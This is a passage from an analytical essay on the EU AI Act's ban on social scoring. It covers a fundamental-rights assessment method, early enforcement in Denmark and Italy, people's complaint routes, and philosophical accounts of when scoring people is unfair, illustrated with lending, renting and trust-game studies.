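A method for assessing effects on fundamental rights could make the ban easier to apply. The legal expert Alessandro Mantelero prepared the method, dated May 2026, for the Commission's research department. According to Rijo, each right gets its own rating, from low to very high, based on the probability and severity of harm, the number of people at risk and how hard the damage would be to repair. Researchers may not add up or average the ratings.

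Suppose a welfare agency rated its fraud score as follows:

| Right | Invented rating | As a number from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | 1 |
| Good administration | Low | 1 |
| Social security | Medium | 2 |
| Non-discrimination | Very high | 4 |

Under the method, the agency still has to deal with a very high risk of discrimination, even though the average is 2, or medium. The method also tries to correct a habit in data protection assessments. These should already consider every right, but according to the note they tend to describe each problem in data protection terms and pay little attention to other rights.

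A record of this kind would make arguments about proportionality more concrete. An authority could ask why the agency rated the harm from a stopped benefit as easy to put right, instead of debating whether the score feels excessive. But measuring harm does not justify the treatment. A municipality that makes people wait longer for a parking permit based on their library books might rate every risk as low and still break the ban, because library use is a context unrelated to parking.

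The note is only advice. It relies on web sources from early 2024 and does not mention the revised dates for the high-risk duties. It is most likely to influence the assessments that lenders and insurers will have to carry out under those duties.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban on social scoring since August 2025. As of early December 2026, no fine, court judgment or reference to the Court of Justice is known to have been based on it. Amnesty International's accusation against Denmark's welfare models comes closest to a public case, but Amnesty made it in a report, not a formal complaint. The French organisations challenging the family benefits score rely on the GDPR and French discrimination law, so if the Conseil d'État refers their case to the Court of Justice, the ruling may not address the ban.

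The maximum penalty is €35 million, or 7% of worldwide turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. For the EU's own institutions, Article 100 of the Act sets the maximum at €1.5 million.

Denmark has done more than most countries to set up supervision. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article on the Danish law, lists three authorities that monitor compliance: the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), the data protection authority and the Court Administration. According to the agency's main guide to the bans, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, it supervises the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, social scoring, scraping facial images and recognising emotions at work or in education. The data protection authority supervises the bans on crime prediction and on sorting people by biometric data.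 A Danish fraud score that broke the bans on both social scoring and crime prediction would therefore fall under both authorities.

In September 2026 Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries. Telemarketing companies seem more likely to break the ban on emotion recognition, for instance by analysing the voices of their staff, than the ban on social scoring. Welfare scores would be a harder test for the agency. Inspecting another public body would also test its independence, because it belongs to the government and runs public systems such as the national login.

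On 14 May 2026, Italy's data protection authority formally warned Myndoor, a start-up near Milan whose plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams infers employees' stress from their chat messages. The authority relied on both the GDPR and the AI Act and imposed no fine, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026). Although the case concerned workers' emotions, an authority could combine the two laws in the same way against a social score, especially one that an employer built from staff chats.

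### Where people can complain

Genicot claims that the ban gives people a strict right, which is true of the ban's content but less true of the means to enforce it. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account in its work. The GDPR goes further by requiring a data protection authority to handle each complaint and tell the person the outcome, and by letting the person take the authority to court if it fails to act.

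Claiming compensation is harder still. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage, but the AI Act does not. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A jobseeker who lost support because of a prohibited score would have to rely on the GDPR or national liability law, both of which involve problems of proof.

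People also need to know that a score exists. Anyone who suspects they have been scored can ask the organisation for their data under the GDPR, then take the answer to the authority that supervises the ban. This takes months and gives the organisation a chance to argue that it has no score, only a list of files to check.

People may have no way to complain if their country has not named an authority. This happened in Denmark with parts of the Act other than the Article 5 bans. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that the Danish law covers only the enforcement of those bans and that further laws are to follow. A bill to extend supervision lapsed because of the March 2026 parliamentary election. When the Act's transparency rules took effect that August, nobody in Denmark was responsible for them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej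 mangler* (2026). Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that people who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

Danes who suspect social scoring are better off because the Agency for Digital Government already supervises that ban. But most scores used in credit, hiring and welfare are probably high-risk rather than prohibited. If parliament doesn't pass the new bill before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, Danes with complaints about those scores could face the same gap in supervision.

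## Ethical accounts of when scoring people is unfair

EU lawmakers set two conditions that make a score unlawful, but they did not explain what principle connects them. The preamble to the AI Act appeals to dignity, non-discrimination, equality and justice. Almost everyone accepts these values, but a landlord could not work out from them whether to check credit scores. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed more exact principles.

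Two earlier cases are good tests of these principles because lawyers could argue either side of both. In one, a lender rejects an application from a nurse with a missed payment because it was submitted after midnight. In the other, a landlord with 40 applicants rejects one because an AI-based credit score puts their chance of paying the rent at 95% and the best applicant's at 98%.

### Why accuracy does not settle relevance

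The lender will first argue that the hour of application improves its forecasts. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. One model uses unpaid phone bills and another uses the hour of application. Each refuses 100 people, 40 of whom would have defaulted. If both models refuse 50 of the same people, the choice of model decides the outcome for 100 others, 50 refused only by the first model and 50 only by the second. The models are equally accurate, so accuracy cannot guide that choice. A lender that prefers the phone bills must think that an unpaid bill is a better reason to refuse someone than a late hour.

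The lender could use both variables instead of choosing between them. Suppose the combined model still refuses 100 people, but 45 of them would have defaulted. The lender then avoids five more bad loans, and five more reliable borrowers get credit. By the same argument, the lender should add library books, friends' debts and ethnic origin, as long as each improves the forecast a little. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States forbid lenders to use ethnic origin, however much it would improve the forecast, so they already accept less accurate scores for the sake of other goals.

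A forecast also leaves open what to do about it, as the Austrian employment service's model showed.

Fair scoring must at least be accurate, because a lender that refuses people over a fact that doesn't predict repayment harms them for no benefit.

### Which data people consider fair

Most people don't think accuracy is enough to make using data fair either. In February 2019, Kiviat surveyed 1,095 American adults about car insurance and lending. They rated how fair it would be to use 16 kinds of data in each business, after reading that every kind helped to predict claims or late repayment. The study's supplement gives the average ratings, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair).

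| Data | Car insurer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Credit score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Social media use | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

Three-quarters of respondents thought it fair for insurers to use speeding tickets, but only a third thought it fair for lenders. The pattern reversed for credit scores, with 68% approving of lenders using them and 36% approving of insurers doing so. Whether people had chosen the behaviour mattered less than one might expect. Respondents rated the use of grocery purchases about as low as the use of race, although people choose their groceries.

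Kiviat also asked respondents for their reasons. Those who approved of a kind of data mostly described a link they could follow, for example that someone who pays the television bill late may also pay a loan late. Far fewer relied on the statistics. Those who disapproved mostly objected that the data lumped together people who deserved different treatment. A count of addresses, for example, is the same whether someone moved because of an eviction or a promotion. Half of respondents thought it fair for an insurer to record how sharply a customer brakes and turns, but only about 30% accepted a record of when or where the customer drives. One pointed out that a person on the road at night might be a shift worker or a drug dealer. The lender that refused the nurse has the same problem. Legislators had raised both concerns in the hearings that Kiviat studied for *The Moral Limits of Predictive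 Practices*.

These ratings measure opinions, which change over time. As Kiviat notes, employers could once defend paying married men more by saying that they had families to support. Respondents also did not know who would gain or lose from each variable. They had no common view on some data, such as lenders' use of past addresses, which 36% called fair and 37% unfair. A regulator who relies on people's reasonable expectations, as the European Commission does, will therefore get a clear answer about groceries but not about past addresses.

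The pattern is probably not only American. In a survey experiment that covered Germany and Spain, Gerdon (2024, *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*) found that a country's level of individualism did not consistently explain how much control its people wanted over their data. Gerdon considers the setting of each use a more helpful guide.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, turned this dependence on setting into a theory. People share information all the time, mostly willingly, but they object when it is passed on in a way that breaks the norms of the setting where they shared it.

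*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) divides a norm of this kind into five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as "in confidence" or "required by law". Suppose a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If the doctor sells the diagnosis to an employer, the recipient and the terms both change, so the sale is wrong unless something justifies it.

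The justification has to account for the interests of those affected, wider values such as freedom and fairness, and the purposes of the setting itself. The last of these distinguishes the theory from an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. For example, patients who expect leaks lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But the same purpose also supports telling health officials about an infectious disease, whether or not the patient agrees.

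Nissenbaum gives tenants' finances as an example of information that people normally expect to share with their landlord. A tenant who hands over a payslip therefore has little reason to object. A credit score is more doubtful, because the landlord gets information that came from lenders through a bureau. In Germany, though, landlords ask for credit reports so often that the established norm probably allows it.

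The theory helps the nurse less. The lender received the time along with the application, so no information reached the wrong party. Nissenbaum worries about data of this sort, such as mouse clicks and bare location coordinates, which seem to mean nothing by themselves, so no norm covers them. They acquire meaning only when a model turns them into a judgement about the person, and it is unclear whether the norms for the raw data are enough to govern that judgement.

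The ban differs from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, though researchers often describe it as a rule of contextual integrity. The theory concerns how information travels, so a carmaker that secretly sells driving records to brokers does wrong even if no insurer raises a price. The ban applies only when someone is treated worse. A municipality that charges €1,000 for one misplaced rubbish bag may have handled its waste records properly under the theory, whose five parts do not include what the recipient does with the information. A collaborator has urged adding use as a sixth part, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. The ban's first condition already works much like that sixth part.

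*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* calls contextual integrity perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, and reports that a review of computer scientists who discuss it found no dissenters. Nissenbaum acknowledges a weakness in the theory. It starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, and norms often become established because they suit powerful people. If landlords ask for credit reports because tenants cannot refuse, the custom is no evidence that the practice is fair. Nissenbaum answers that the theory's second stage, which weighs interests, values and purposes, can expose such customs. That is true, but the judgement then depends on the second stage, and two people who agree on every norm can still disagree about the purpose of renting out a flat.

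An alternative is to focus less on where data travels. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that laws and technical safeguards should aim to prevent specific harms, because stopping disclosure altogether is close to impossible. This approach fits the nurse's case, where the harm is easy to identify, better than the case of the drivers whose records a company sold without affecting their premiums.

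### When the same people set the norm and benefit from it

Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, built a small social scoring system that deliberately crossed from one setting into another. In June 2023, 390 people, most of them young, played a game in laboratories at two German universities. In each of 18 rounds, one player could send another up to 10 units, which were doubled, and the recipient decided how much to return. A player who received 20 units had to return 15 to leave both with the same amount. Each player's score began at 1,000, and players who returned less than the equalising amount lost points they could not regain.

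The players then imagined that their own city had adopted the score. Some received cultural benefits, and others a better chance of a university place. Anyone with 985 points or fewer received nothing.

Of the 375 people in the analysis, 283 had good scores and 92 had bad ones. On a five-point scale, good scorers rated the system's legitimacy at 3.34 and bad scorers at 2.90. Whether the score affected cultural benefits or university places made no significant difference to these ratings. Bad scorers intended to behave better in future, but the researchers could not trace this intention to a belief that the system was legitimate, as they could for good scorers. Even among good scorers, those who felt the system invaded their privacy thought it less just.

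The study had no comparison group whose score stayed within the game, so it can't show that using the score elsewhere was what bothered people. Players also earned their scores through their own choices, and those who returned less money may have disliked being judged from the start. But the result is a good reason for caution about established norms. Three-quarters of the players had good scores, so an average opinion of the system would mostly reflect the people it rewarded.

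### Separate spheres

Nissenbaum's theory builds on *Spheres of Justice* (1983) by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, which is about goods rather than information. Walzer argued that each kind of good has its own meaning in a society, which determines how it should be distributed. Medical care should go to the sick, public office to the qualified, and luxuries to whoever will pay for them. He accepted large inequalities within one sphere, meaning one kind of good, but thought it unjust for success in one sphere to bring success in the others, as when a rich person can buy a court's verdict as well as a yacht. Walzer calls a good dominant if having it brings all the others.

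A landlord who checks payment records is hardly treating tenants unfairly, because flats are mostly sold or rented on a market, where ability to pay is what counts. That changes if the same score also decides who gets a job, insurance and a phone contract. Good credit then becomes a dominant good, meaning one that controls access to other goods, and a tenant who loses the flat loses the others for the same reason. No single company causes this, because each uses the score only for its own decision. Regulators who enforce the ban on social scoring examine one system at a time, so they would probably miss it.

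Walzer's principle also rules out practices that involve no AI, such as China's court blacklist, because debt is a poor reason to keep someone off a high-speed train.

Walzer's principle concerns the reason for a decision, not the origin of the data. Suppose a city uses AI to search school meal records for the families in greatest need and moves them up the queue for council flats. This fits the principle on one common view of council housing, that it should go to those who need it most. But other families would wait longer because of school data, so under the ban the city would have to show that school meals and housing are connected.

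The nurse has no complaint under Walzer's principle, because the lender used facts from the sphere of lending to make a lending decision. This result seems wrong, and it shows that a decision can be unfair without crossing a boundary between spheres.

In a 1983 review of Walzer's book, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that people disagree about what goods mean, and that Walzer's method gives no way to decide who is right. For example, a tenants' association may see a flat as a home, which everyone needs, while a landlord sees it as an investment. Telling both to use only reasons that belong to housing does not help, because they disagree about which reasons those are.

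### What people do and whom they resemble

Many people would explain the nurse's case more simply, by saying that working nights is not the nurse's fault. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known version of this idea in 1989, when he argued that egalitarians should aim to remove disadvantages that people are not responsible for. Under this principle, a score may count people's conduct against them, but not their age, origins or bad luck.

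Whether the landlord may hold a low score against the tenant then depends on why it is low. The landlord may do so if the tenant spent the rent money on holidays, but not if they fell ill. Ordinary credit scores don't make this distinction, which the American insurance rules on illness and divorce are meant to restore.

A principle of responsibility would prohibit much that the ban allows, such as refusing loans because of a low income that the applicant did nothing to cause. But it gives little reason to object when a municipality uses misplaced rubbish to decide how long residents wait for a parking permit, because residents can control where they leave their rubbish. Objecting to that practice also requires a principle about contexts.

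Jonathan Wolff, a British philosopher, argued in 1998 that people must reveal humiliating facts to get help if an institution wants to know whether they are responsible for their situation. A landlord who wanted to judge tenants only on what they were responsible for would need a tenant's medical history and an account of their divorce. A score that followed responsibility more closely would require more surveillance.

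A different objection is that a score judges people by others who resemble them. This applies even when the data concern the person's own conduct. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, rejected the objection in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He discussed the American rule that airline pilots had to retire at 60, which seems to ignore the individual because many pilots of 61 fly well. A medical test would also rest on a generalisation, that pilots with similar results tended to have accidents. An interviewer's impression of a candidate is a generalisation too, drawn from fewer cases. On this view, every way of judging people groups them with others, and we can choose only how finely to group them.

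Schauer thought some accurate generalisations are still unacceptable. Officials tend to give race more weight than the evidence supports, for example, and using it can deepen an existing stigma. The hour of a loan application has no similar history of misuse or stigma, so if it does predict default, Schauer's argument gives the nurse little basis for objecting.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Benjamin Eidelson both take seriously the demand to treat people as individuals, but neither thinks it rules out using statistics. They differ on what a decision-maker owes the person.

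The Danish philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. On this view, a lender that adds the hour of application to its model treats the nurse more as an individual than before. He does not think that a right to be treated as an individual makes statistical discrimination wrong in itself. Using his definition to guide scoring would also push companies to keep ever larger files on people, which is the opposite of what Nissenbaum recommends.

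Eidelson, an American legal scholar, ties the demand to autonomy in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He argues that people shape their own lives through their choices. Anyone judging them should therefore give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of those choices, and should not predict their behaviour in a way that belittles their ability to choose. If the nurse's file shows 40 payments on time and one missed, a model that counts only the missed payment and the hour gives the nurse's own record too little weight. If the file contains only the missed payment, the lender meets the first requirement, and the nurse has a weaker complaint than most people would expect.

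The ban allows some practices that would be wrong on Eidelson's view. For example, a car insurer probably does not violate the ban if it charges a 19-year-old the standard high price for young drivers and ignores two years of careful driving recorded by its own devices.

Wilfried Hinsch focuses on the consequences of a prediction. Hinsch accepts that statistical selection can be fair, but requires that the burdens on each person be proportionate and fit a just distribution of benefits and burdens across society. This account comes closest to the ban's second condition, and it fits the nurse's case well. One lender's refusal may be a small burden, but if every lender bought the same model, the nurse could not borrow anywhere until the shifts changed.

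### Reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford argued that European data protection law gives people much stronger rights over the data they provide than over the conclusions companies draw from it. A person can correct a wrong address, for example, but has far weaker rights to challenge a company's conclusion that they are unreliable.

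"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes that companies should have to justify an inference in advance if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, is hard to verify, and is used in important decisions. The company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this particular decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. The person could challenge the result afterwards.

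The lender could meet the accuracy requirement with its repayment figures, but it would struggle to justify holding the hour of application against a borrower. The landlord would struggle even to show that credit scores predict unpaid rent.

Unlike the ban, this duty could apply even where a company treats nobody worse. If a shop infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant and sends her vouchers for nappies, she is no worse off under the ban's conditions, but others in her household may learn something she had not told them. The duty does much less to limit the consequences of an inference. A child protection agency could correctly infer that a parent has missed several doctors' appointments and still be wrong to remove the child for that reason.

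Only some inferences can be verified. A life insurer that suspects a customer of smoking can ask. But a lender that refuses a loan because it predicts default cannot find out whether it was wrong, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. If every inference had to be verifiable, no lender could use a credit score. Wachter and Mittelstadt avoid this problem by treating low verifiability as a reason to require a justification for an inference, not to forbid it.

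The outcome therefore depends mostly on what "acceptable" means, and the company proposes the first definition. Wachter and Mittelstadt offer a good procedure for arguing about relevance, but they still need a principle such as Nissenbaum's or Walzer's to settle the argument.

### Comparing the alternatives

Defenders of scoring often reply that somebody has to decide who gets a flat, so a score should be judged against the other ways of choosing. A landlord could take the first person to call, which favours people who can use the phone at work, or go by impressions at the viewing, and may prefer people with familiar surnames. Compared with these methods, a score looks quite attractive.

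But the landlord could draw lots. Suppose the 40 applicants have a 95% chance of paying on average, and the best has a 98% chance. With the three-month deposit from the earlier calculation, a lottery costs the landlord about €90 on average. If the same people applied for 40 such flats and the best-scoring applicant won each time, the weaker applicants might never get one. With lotteries, each of them would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one flat.

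Loans are not scarce in the same way, because the lender can lend to everyone who applies after midnight if it accepts the losses. In the earlier example, 80 applicants were refused loans because of the midnight variable, and 64 of them would have repaid. Suppose the lender earns €300 from each good loan and loses €1,500 on each default. Lending to all 80 would bring in €19,200 and lose €24,000, so the lender is €4,800 better off refusing them. But if a loan is worth even €100 to each person who repays it, those 64 people lose €6,400 in total. Whether refusing them is the better alternative therefore depends on whether the applicants' gains count as well as the lender's.

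By this reasoning, some human decisions that the ban cannot cover are wrong, such as those of a caseworker who picks out suspects by instinct and does worse than a score would. Some scores that the ban probably prohibits are acceptable, such as the second check that uses phone data to give rejected tenants another chance.

How fair the comparison is depends on which alternative the defender of scoring picks. Almost any score looks good against a prejudiced caseworker, but a simple checklist or a random draw may do nearly as well with much less data. Applicants can also argue with a caseworker, which has some value even when the caseworker is wrong more often than the score.

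An average improvement can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags ran an earlier version of the trust game in Munich in 2022, with 148 people in the analysis. The score was used only in the setting where it was earned. In two groups, players could look up a grade from A to E for how fairly their partner returned money before sending any themselves. One of these groups knew only the grades, and the other also knew the points behind them. A third group had no scores and received reminders to be fair.

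| | Reminders only | Grades only | Grades and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Average share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Average earnings per round | 13.14 | 13.42 | 14.95 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest earner in a community | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

On these figures, the most transparent score was clearly the best alternative, since people earned more and their earnings were more equal. It was also the harshest on people with low grades. Under this score, players who checked a partner's grade sent someone with a C about 6.7 fewer units, out of a possible 10, than someone with an A, after adjusting for players' experiences and backgrounds. The difference was 3.5 when players knew only the grades.

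The groups were small and most players were students, so the exact figures may not apply to a city or a bank. The score measured how people had returned money and affected only who would send them money, so neither Nissenbaum nor Walzer gives the players with a C much reason to object. Those players' best complaint is Hinsch's, that the penalty was out of proportion to what they had done.
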